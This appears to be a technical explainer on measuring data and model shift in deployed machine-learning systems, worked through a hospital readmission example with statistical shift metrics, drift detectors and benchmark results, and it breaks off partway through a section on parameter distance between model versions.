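# Measuring data and model shift in deployed machine-learning systems, and the limits of shift metrics for detecting feedback effects

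## What data shift, model shift and feedback effects are

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past records, that turns known facts about a case (the inputs, X) into an estimate of what will happen (the outcome, Y). Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to predict who will fall ill again. The cases a model is used on rarely match the records it was trained on. Data shift is any change between two periods in how inputs and outcomes occur together. Model shift is the change in the model when its owners retrain it on newer records. Much data shift would happen with or without the model, because populations age and epidemics come and go. Some data shift happens because people act on the model's predictions and their actions change what later records contain. This is called a feedback effect. Statistical measures can quantify the size of a shift,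 but an outside change and a feedback effect can produce exactly the same values.

### The joint distribution and the types of shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month, of whom 200 are frail and 800 are not. Frailty is the only input, and the outcome is readmission, a return to hospital within 30 days. Without any follow-up after discharge, 40% of the frail patients and 10% of the others return, so each group has 80 readmissions and the overall rate is 16%. The systematic review *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* gives a similar rate of about 15% for acute patients in the United States. Four probabilities make up the hospital's joint distribution. Of all patients, 8% are frail and return, 12% are frail and do not return, 8% are not frail and return,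 and 72% are not frail and do not return.

Anyone can split a joint distribution into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The product P(X) · P(Y|X) starts with who the patients are and then asks what happens to them. The product P(Y) · P(X|Y) starts with what happened and asks whom it happened to. For frail patients who return, the two products are 20% × 40% and 16% × 50%, and both come to 8%. The standard types of shift come from letting one factor move while its partner stays still, or from watching one factor alone:

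- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. If a nursing home opened nearby and 300 of the 1,000 patients were now frail, with each group's risk as before, readmissions would rise from 160 to 190.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. More or fewer people have the outcome, but those who have it look as they always did.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, so that the same inputs lead to different outcomes. A new drug that halved the risk of frail patients would have this effect.

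*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Pneumonia cases make up 0.1% of its training data, but in January the unchanged model detects pneumonia in 5% of patients. An outbreak has increased the number of cases, while the disease still looks the same on an X-ray. The types of shift overlap in this example, because a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak than in summer, so P(Y|X) changes too. Distinguishing label shift from other changes in P(Y|X) requires checking whether P(X|Y) has stayed the same.

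*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) criticizes the field's inconsistent terminology and tries to standardize it. Covariate shift is also called "population drift", and label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". One definition the paper cites treats covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. The paper's own scheme reserves covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. When the inputs cause the outcome, the scheme counts a change in P(Y|X) as concept shift only if P(X) stays fixed. The broader sense of concept shift, any change in P(Y|X), is more convenient for deployed systems, where several things tend to change at once.

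According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate shift and label shift remain the most popular assumptions, partly because they keep the calculations manageable, though critics find them too narrow for common tasks. Some assumption is necessary when the new records contain inputs but no outcomes yet, because if anything may have changed, the inputs alone don't support any useful conclusion about the outcomes.

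### The hospital puts a model to use

Suppose the hospital now deploys a model that predicts both risks correctly. It flags anyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more, which means all 200 frail patients and nobody else. Nurses follow up the flagged patients after discharge, which halves their risk from 40% to 20%.

| Each month | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 200 | 200 |
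| Other patients | 800 | 800 |
| Readmissions among the frail | 80 | 40 |
| Readmissions among the others | 80 | 80 |
| All readmissions | 160 | 120 |
| Frail share of readmissions | one half | one third |

This is concept shift, even in the strict sense of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, because P(X) has not changed and P(Y|X) has changed for frail patients. The frail share of readmitted patients has dropped from one half to one third, whereas label shift would have left it unchanged. Somebody who tracked only the overall readmission rate, which fell from 16% to 12%, might mistake the change for label shift. Under a label shift of the same size, 60 of the 120 readmitted patients would be frail. One in seven of the patients who were not readmitted would also be frail, as before, so the hospital would have about 186 frail patients a month instead of 200.

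In other settings, a feedback effect can be label shift. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) uses the term for the self-fulfilling prophecy in lending, where a forecast of default helps cause the default. The term applies only if the additional defaulters have the same mix of features as the earlier ones. It doesn't apply to the hospital's follow-up, which changes the mix because it reaches only frail patients.

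### Changes in the data, changes in the model, and where they come from

The hospital's model has so far stayed exactly as it was, so there is data shift and no model shift. If the hospital retrains on the new records, the predicted risk for a frail patient goes from 40% to 20%, and that is model shift. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, describe how each kind of change can set off the other. Algorithmic recourse is advice to people whom a model has turned down, telling them what to change in order to succeed next time. When some loan applicants follow the advice, the data shift. The retrained model then draws its line between good and bad risks in a new place, the next applicants need to change less to cross it, and after several rounds the bank is lending to more people who are, on average, less creditworthy. (The phrase "model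 drift" is best avoided here, since some medical authors use it for a changed relation between predictors and outcomes, which is a shift in the data.)

Data shift is exogenous if it would have happened without the system, and endogenous if the deployed system causes it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both with hospitals. An ageing population is an exogenous shift, while a triage model that alters which patients arrive, and when, causes an endogenous one. Some of the literature calls endogenous shift "performative", after the philosophers' term for utterances that change the world by being spoken. Perdomo and colleagues brought the word into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their central object is the distribution map D(θ), a function that takes a model with parameters θ and returns the data distribution that results from deploying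 it. In the hospital example, D(θ) gives the right-hand column of the table for a model that flags the frail and the left-hand column for a model that flags nobody.

Real shift is seldom purely one or the other. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here Pₜ is a distribution that drifts for reasons unrelated to the model, and αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, is its weight. The model affects all the data when αₜ = 0 and none when αₜ = 1. This is as if a share αₜ of the patients came from wards where nobody looks at the predictions. Standard drift detectors show only that the mixture has changed. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that an alarm from such a detector doesn't show whether the model or what they call intrinsic drift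 caused the change.

### How a system changes its later data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) classifies feedback loops by which stage of the decision process a decision later affects. The process starts with a person from a wider population, who has traits such as a real ability to repay. The system works from measured features, such as a credit score. A model trained on earlier features and outcomes makes a prediction, someone makes a decision, and an outcome follows. The decision can later affect every stage except the computation of the prediction, which gives five types of feedback loop. These five types covered all the examples in the 24 papers that Pagan et al. reviewed.

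A decision can determine which outcomes are recorded. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, an employer learns the skills only of the people it hires, and police record crime only where they patrol. Pagan and colleagues call this the ML model feedback loop, because the unrecorded outcomes are missing from the data used for the next round of training. The loop can occur even if the population doesn't change.

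In the outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the outcome that the model predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The hospital example also fits here. Pagan and colleagues call this a loop only if someone reuses the altered outcomes, for instance to retrain the model, but the feedback effect on the data is present from the first month of follow-up, whether or not anyone retrains.

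Two kinds of feedback loop act through people's characteristics. In an individual feedback loop, the system changes the characteristic itself, as when news recommendations change a reader's political opinions. In a feature feedback loop, the system changes the recorded features. News recommendations can affect how long a reader spends on each topic, which the recommender records as a feature, even if the reader's opinions stay the same. People sometimes respond to a system deliberately. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule becomes better qualified, while one who only drills for the entrance test just raises their score.

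Finally, a decision can affect who appears in the data at all. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop. For example, speech recognition has worked less well for non-native speakers. If they stop using a product, its maker receives recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. This is hard to notice from the data because those users are no longer in them.

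The routes do not correspond one-to-one with the types of shift. Follow-up at the hospital produces concept shift, and the triage model produces covariate shift. A lender that decides on recorded features alone will see P(X) change among its borrowers while P(Y|X) stays the same, even though the applicants have not changed. So the type of a shift does not reveal its cause. Several loops can also run at once (lending can involve all five) and at different speeds. Follow-up affects an outcome immediately, whereas disappointed users leave over months. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) concludes that operators of models that induce concept shift need to record predictions alongside inputs and outcomes, or they will be unable to foresee what a new model would do to P(Y|X).

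### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating loops

A feedback loop is self-fulfilling when acting on a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating when it makes that outcome less likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of each. In the self-fulfilling example, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%. This patient and others like them die without it, and the retrained model puts the chance of survival at 0%. In the self-defeating example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, which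 prevent the fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

Authors often call these loops "positive" and "negative". Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies its input, while other people mean that it has good results, so the ECMO loop, in which patients die, is positive in the engineering sense. Gower-Winter and colleagues instead classify loops by whether cases similar to the one predicted become more or less frequent afterwards. That suits fraud detection, where fraudsters abandon a trick once the detector catches it. By this criterion the hospital's loop would be neither positive nor negative, because 200 frail patients arrive every month regardless, even though the loop is plainly self-defeating in the clinical sense.

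Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a feedback loop does good. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analysed a setting that, like the hospital, has one yes-or-no feature, treatment decided by a threshold on predicted risk, and an unchanged P(X). They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting half. At the hospital, the AUC falls from about 0.68 to 0.58 as the model helps to prevent 40 readmissions a month. In the paper's cancer example, by contrast, a clinic gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good predicted survival, which excludes those with fast-growing tumours. These tumours respond best to radiation, so the excluded patients die sooner and the AUC rises.

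They also proved that, in this setting, if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment, then either no treatment changed or the treatments that changed had no effect. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe the general pattern that the better a model and its interventions work, the sooner the model seems to decay.

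### Why the cause matters for retraining

The usual response to a shift is to retrain, which is sensible for outside changes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists older patients, new treatments and new ways of measuring among the reasons prediction models need regular updates. Suppose the new drug had halved the risk of frail patients at a hospital with no follow-up. The hospital's records would match the right-hand column of the table exactly. A retrained model would put frail patients' risk at 20%, which is their actual risk without follow-up, and nobody would need a flag under the 30% rule.

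If follow-up is the cause, retraining gives the same 20% and removes the same flags. But 20% is a frail patient's risk with follow-up, and the risk without it is still 40%. Without the flags, the nurses stop following up, and readmissions go back to 160. Retraining also reduced a mortality model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) by 9 to 39 percent in a simulation with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions, HealthDay (2023) reported.

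Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* that even a correct ranking of patients by risk does not identify who will benefit from follow-up. To decide whom to contact, the hospital has to compare each patient's risk with and without follow-up. But once the model is running, the hospital's records no longer include any frail patients who were not followed up.

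## Measures of data shift and how well they detect known changes

An analyst measures data shift by comparing a reference window of earlier records, such as the hospital's last month without the model, with a current window of newer ones. A shift measure expresses the difference as a number, and a significance test shows how often chance alone would produce a number at least that large. The analyst also has to choose whether to compare inputs, predictions or outcomes. At the hospital, that choice matters more than the choice of formula, because follow-up changed neither the share of frail patients nor the share of flagged patients, so every measure described here is zero on both.

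### Measures for a single variable

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where a bank may wait 12 months to learn who defaults and wants an earlier sign that its customers have changed. The analyst sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of reference cases in bin j, and Pⱼ is the share of current cases. No term can be negative, and the index is zero only if the two shares match in every bin. An index below 0.1 is customarily read as no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and one above 0.25 as a substantial change (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

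For the hospital's outcomes, the two bins are patients who return within 30 days and patients who do not. Readmission fell from 16% to 12%, so the PSI is

(0.12 − 0.16) · ln(0.12/0.16) + (0.88 − 0.84) · ln(0.88/0.84) ≈ 0.013

This is far below 0.1, although flagged patients' risk has halved. Only one patient in five is frail, and the others still have 80 readmissions a month, which dilutes the change. Among frail patients alone, the PSI on readmission is 0.196, but an analyst would find this only by examining them separately. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies on monitoring, that failures often occur in subsets of cases where global metrics don't reveal them. The customary levels are lenient for inputs too. If the new nursing home raised the frail share from 20% to 30%, the PSI on frailty would be only 0.054.

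The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bins. It uses the cumulative distribution F(z), the share of cases with a value of z or less, and takes the largest gap between the two windows:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|

With readmission coded as 1 and no readmission as 0, the gap at the hospital is 0.04. The statistic requires values with a natural order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that records whether customers applied in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These channels have no natural order, so the size of the largest gap would depend on the order in which someone listed them.

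The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps over the whole scale instead of taking the largest:

W = ∫ |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)| dz

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every patient were ten years older, the distance on age would be ten years. It keeps growing as two groups move further apart, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic reaches its maximum of 1 once they no longer overlap. The Wasserstein distance is in the variable's own units, so an analyst has to rescale the variables before comparing a distance in years with one in dollars. For readmission coded as 0 or 1, the distance is again 0.04.

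### Measures for many variables at once

A change can affect how variables occur together while leaving each one's own distribution alone. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two windows' averages that any function from a certain class of smooth functions can produce. In practice nobody has to search for that function, because a kernel k, which gives the similarity of any two records, is enough to compute the answer. For m reference records uᵢ and n current records vᵢ, the unbiased estimate is

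MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(vᵢ, vⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ k(uᵢ, vⱼ)

The three parts are the average similarity within the reference window, the average similarity within the current window, and twice the average similarity between the two windows. The within-window averages leave out the comparison of each record with itself, which would inflate them. The estimate can therefore be slightly negative when nothing has changed.

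Suppose the kernel is 1 for two patients with the same outcome and 0 otherwise. The probability that two randomly chosen patients have the same outcome is 0.7312 if both are from the month before the model was in use, 0.7888 if both are from a month with the model, and 0.7584 if one is from each month. MMD² is then 0.7312 + 0.7888 − 2 × 0.7584 = 0.0032.

An MMD² value means little by itself, since doubling the kernel would double it. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values from different kernels are not comparable, and compares kernels by how often a permutation test detects a real difference. In this test, the analyst pools the records, then repeatedly shuffles the labels that show which window each came from and recomputes MMD², for example 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results at least as large as the original. The test works because the labels would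 be interchangeable if the distributions were the same.

The classifier two-sample test takes a more direct route. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label the reference records 0 and an equal number of current records 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to tell which window a record came from.
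4. Compute its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the result to expect from guessing.

Without shift, the classifier's accuracy on n test records follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Unlike MMD², accuracy is an easily interpreted measure of the shift's size. A test based on it can also detect shifts more often than an MMD test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to distinguish conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning with about 215 test examples. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial, the full MMD test in 91% of trials, and a faster approximation to MMD in 26%.

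At the hospital, the best possible classifier would assign frail patients who returned to the old month and frail patients who did not return to the new one. For everyone else it could only guess. Its accuracy would be 52%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power of the test, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference, as

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where ε is the accuracy above one half, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. If the hospital compares one month with another and keeps half of the 2,000 records for testing, the power is about 35%. Raising it to 80% takes about 3,900 test records. Among frail patients alone, the best accuracy is 60%, and just 200 test records give a power of about 89%.

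| Measure | Frailty or flags | Readmission, all patients | Readmission, frail patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| MMD² (same-outcome kernel) | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 50% | 52% | 60% |

### Estimating label shift without outcomes

The last two columns of the table require outcomes, which arrive late. Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues proposed alongside their pneumonia example, estimates how common each outcome has become from new predictions, without new outcomes. It works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, provided that P(X|Y) has stayed the same, every outcome that occurs now also occurred in the reference data, and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. For a yes-or-no outcome, the last condition means that the classifier's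 predictions must depend at least somewhat on the true outcome.

The method has four steps, here with the hospital's numbers:

1. On reference records with known outcomes, tabulate how often each prediction occurs with each outcome. This is the confusion matrix C. Since the model flags exactly the frail patients, its entries are the joint probabilities from before follow-up: 8% and 12% for frail patients who did and did not return, and 8% and 72% for the others.
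2. On new records, count the predictions. The model flags 20% of patients and leaves 80% unflagged. Call these shares μ.
3. Solve C · w = μ, where each entry of w is the new frequency of an outcome divided by its old frequency. The equations are 0.08w₁ + 0.12w₀ = 0.20 and 0.08w₁ + 0.72w₀ = 0.80, and the solution is w₁ = w₀ = 1.
4. Multiply the old frequencies by these ratios. The estimated readmission rate is 16% × 1 = 16%.

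The true rate is 12%. The estimator finds no label shift because its only data from the new month are frailty and flags, which have not changed. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, outcome frequencies have changed if and only if prediction frequencies have, so an analyst can test for label shift by running any two-sample test on the predictions. But here follow-up changed the mix of patients who are readmitted, which violates the assumption that P(X|Y) stays fixed.

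If the readmission rate had fallen to 12% through a true label shift, the hospital would have flagged about 186 patients instead of 200, and the same equations would have given exactly 12%. The nursing home causes a different error. With 300 patients flagged, the method estimates a readmission rate of 44%, but the real rate is 19%, because the method attributes all the additional flags to additional readmissions even though most frail patients are not readmitted.

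When the assumptions do hold, the ratios can also serve as weights on the old training records, so that a retrained classifier fits the new outcome frequencies. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated ratios by a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

with n reference records, m new records and k possible outcomes. The number σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, and a better classifier makes it larger. For the hospital's flag, σ is about 0.065, against 0.16 for a perfect classifier, which makes this bound about six times as large.

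### Detectors for streams

Some systems process records one by one and need an alarm soon after a change. Many detectors for such streams monitor whether the model's latest predictions were right. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. It considers splits of the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older part. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users need not guess in advance how fast the data will change, and proved bounds on its false alarms and missed changes. The simplest version of the threshold is

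√( ln(4n/δ) · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 )

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) instead tracks the running error rate after i cases, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It also stores the lowest values so far, p_min and s_min. According to *skmultiflow.drift detection.DDM*, a documentation page for the data-stream software library scikit-multiflow, DDM issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

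To use either detector, the hospital must define an error. Suppose it treats a flag as a forecast of readmission. Without follow-up, 120 frail patients did not return and 80 others did, so the error rate was 20%. With follow-up the errors are 160 and 80, or 24%. The 40 additional errors are the 40 readmissions that the nurses prevented. If DDM had been running for one month before follow-up began, and errors arrived at exactly their average rate, it would issue a warning after about 600 more patients and signal drift after about 4,000. ADWIN with the simple threshold and δ = 0.05 would need nearly nine months of patients on each side of the split, because its threshold allows for the many splits it tries. (Implementations usually have a tighter threshold that takes the variance into account.)

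Now suppose the hospital counts the model as forecasting readmission only when the predicted risk is above 50%. The model then never forecasts a readmission, and its error rate falls from 16% to 12%. DDM responds only to rising errors, so it would raise no alarm. The same follow-up data can therefore suggest decay or improvement, depending on how the hospital defines a forecast of readmission.

### Tests with inserted shifts

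In real data, nobody knows exactly when the distribution changed, so researchers insert changes themselves and count how often a method detects them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, did this with two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They left the training images alone and altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images by adding random noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them by small, medium or large amounts, or by making subtle changes designed to fool a classifier. They also tested a shift in which they removed images of one class. They then ran each method on between 10 and 10,000 test images to test, at the 5% level, whether P(X) had changed.

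The best method applied a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each class probability predicted by an ordinary image classifier, then corrected for the number of tests. Averaged over all shifts, its detection rate was 47% with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. MMD on the raw pixels detected 28% of shifts with 100 images and 55% with 1,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones, much like the test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, detected 21% with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

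Detection rates for individual shifts varied widely around these averages. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 96% of large shifts, 66% of medium ones and 40% of small ones. Removing images of one class, which is a label shift, was hard to detect, with a detection rate of 7% with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. The faintest noise was detected only about 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

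Most research on stream detectors relies on artificial data. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) explains that generators let researchers set the moment of change, at the risk of producing data unlike any real stream. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, instead inserted changes into seven real datasets, on subjects such as electricity prices and forest cover. They shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already had, picked a random moment between 50% and 80% of the way through, and applied one of four changes from then on:

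- Feature filtering drops every record in which a chosen feature is above its median.
- Feature permutation puts the columns in a different order.
- Class prior drift drops some records of one class.
- Class label swap gives all records of one class the label of another.

They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change, with both abrupt and gradual versions. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 500 to 2,500 records of the change, depending on the dataset. The researchers tuned each of 14 detectors on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. They scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of changes detected). These are the average F1 scores of four detectors for abrupt changes:

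| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| SEED (compares older and newer errors) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ABCD(X) (uses only features) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The label swap most resembles follow-up at the hospital, since the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. ABCD(X) never detected it, as Cerqueira and colleagues expected of a detector without access to labels. But the lack of labels doesn't explain all of its misses. Dropping records of one class also changes the mix of features, and feature filtering changes it directly, yet ABCD(X) missed both almost every time. It compresses the features and monitors how well it can reconstruct them, and the records that remain after filtering are probably as easy to reconstruct as before.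 A detector can therefore miss a shift in a variable it has access to if it reduces that variable to a number the shift doesn't affect.

Even the error-based detectors did poorly on this benchmark. ADWIN detected 40% to 55% of abrupt changes, and its F1 scores were low mainly because of false alarms. DDM detected 69% to 89% of gradual changes, but only 4% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) got a different result for DDM in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, which tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. DDM was slow but raised few false alarms, while ADWIN detected the most changes and raised more false alarms. Settings probably explain part of the disagreement, because Iovine and colleagues kept each detector's defaults, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues let tuning lower DDM's alarm level from three standard deviations to as little as 1.75.

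A detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM went about 238,000 records between false alarms with one simple classifier, ranking first of three detectors, but only about 1,400 with another, ranking last. Similarly, Cerqueira and colleagues found that ADWIN's F1 score for label swaps in the electricity data ranged from 0.19 to 0.68 depending on the classifier. To limit this effect, Iovine and colleagues ran their main comparison in nine configurations with a deliberately simple classifier that counts recent outcomes in the cells of a grid. No detector was best on every criterion. In both benchmarks, gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones.

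### Choices that decide the result

An analyst can keep the reference window fixed or move it forward. If the hospital always compares outcomes with the month before the model was deployed, the PSI is 0.013 every month. If it compares each month with the previous one, the PSI is 0.013 once and then zero, even though the effect of follow-up continues. If the nurses had introduced follow-up gradually, so that the readmission rate fell by 0.4 percentage points a month for ten months, each month-to-month comparison would give a PSI of about 0.0001, and only the fixed window would show the total change. However, a comparison with a fixed window also includes every outside change since the reference date, so an analyst could mistake the effects of winter for drift. A reference window that starts after deployment already contains the effect of follow-up, so comparisons with it cannot show that effect.

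PSI registers only changes in the share of cases in each bin. If the hospital puts all patients over 65 in one bin, further ageing within that group leaves the index unchanged. Very small bins can inflate the index. A bin that shrinks from 5% of cases to 0.01% adds 0.31 to the PSI by itself, and one that empties completely makes it infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares PSI with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2. This limit prevents extreme values but also makes the measure less sensitive to real shifts.

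The kernel has a similar role in MMD. Rabanser and colleagues used a common kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between records. If σ is far too large, all records count as similar, and if it is far too small, each record resembles only itself. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that the power of tests like MMD falls polynomially as the number of variables grows, provided that the difference between the distributions stays comparable. This helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues did better with MMD after compressing each image to 32 numbers (61% detection with 1,000 images, against 55% on raw pixels). MMD also becomes slow on large samples, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues stopped using it beyond 1,000 test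 images.

Testing many features one at a time takes little computation but produces false alarms. With 20 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.25%. Repeating a single test every month for a year also gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the months are independent.

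Delayed outcomes limit the choice of variable. The hospital cannot compute a month's readmission rate until 30 days after that month's last discharge. Banks and hospitals rely on measures of inputs and predictions because they are available immediately, but for follow-up these measures never rise above zero.

### Significance, size and harm

A small p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be tiny. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore propose a measure that doesn't depend on sample size. It divides the change in each bin by √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)), the standard deviation for a single case, and takes an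 average weighted by qⱼ. They regard values above 0.1 as practically significant, and the bank's change scores 0.01.

The hospital's drop in readmissions scores 0.109, so it just counts as practically significant, while its PSI of 0.013 counts as no substantial change. The drop is also statistically significant, since a standard comparison of 160 readmissions in 1,000 with 120 in 1,000 gives a p-value of about 1%. Du Pisanie and colleagues compute critical values for PSI by simulating samples from the reference shares. Under their method, any PSI above about 0.004 would be significant for two bins and 1,000 patients. The 0.1 level is therefore about 26 times the threshold for statistical significance here, and the ratio would be far greater for a bank with a million customers.

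The statistical significance and size of a shift do not show whether it harms accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, which many researchers assume to be random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not harm the classifier. Photographs of objects from new angles also produced a clear shift without reducing accuracy. To separate harmless shifts from harmful ones, the researchers trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from the original ones, had the most typical new images labelled, and checked the original model's accuracy on those. This requires labelling far fewer images than checking them all, but someone must still be able to supply correct labels.

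The hospital also has to distinguish a drop in accuracy from harm to patients. If its flags are counted as forecasts, the model's error rate rose because patients did better. Leest and colleagues describe a website whose logs show a sudden fall in visits by younger users, which triggers a drift alert. A marketing campaign may have temporarily brought in older shoppers, a competitor's sale may have drawn the younger ones away, or a software fault may have corrupted the records. The alert is the same in all three cases, but the right response is to wait in the first, retrain the model in the second and repair the software in the third.

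### Inserted shifts do not react to the model

The benchmarks cannot show whether a detector can recognize feedback, because their shifts do not depend on predictions. Rabanser and colleagues altered their test images in advance. Cerqueira and colleagues used a function to change each record before the model made its prediction. Their model learned from every record, but neither what it learned nor what it predicted affected later records.

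A detector scores well when it responds soon after a change and seldom at other times. To test whether it can also identify the cause of a change, a benchmark would need pairs of streams with the same change but different causes. The hospital's follow-up and the drug that halves frail patients' risk are such a pair. Their records are identical, so any detector that receives only those records must give the same result for both.

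Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the records, which also removes the order in which one month's predictions could affect the next month's data. The inserted changes continue however the model is used, whereas readmissions at the hospital would return to 160 a month if it stopped flagging patients.

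## Measures of change between successive versions of a model

If the hospital retrains its model on records from the months with follow-up, a frail patient's predicted risk falls from 40% to 20%, while everyone else's stays at 10%. An analyst can measure this model shift by comparing the two versions' parameters, predicted probabilities, resulting decisions, or test scores. Altmeyer and colleagues use five measures that together cover all of these, and the measures can give very different results for the same pair of versions.

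### Parameter distance and disagreement

Suppose the hospital's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability p:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b · frail

Here frail is 1 for a frail patient and 0 for anyone else. Retraining leaves a at −2.20 and lowers b from 1.79 to 0.81. Altmeyer and colleagues measure parameter distance as

Δ = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

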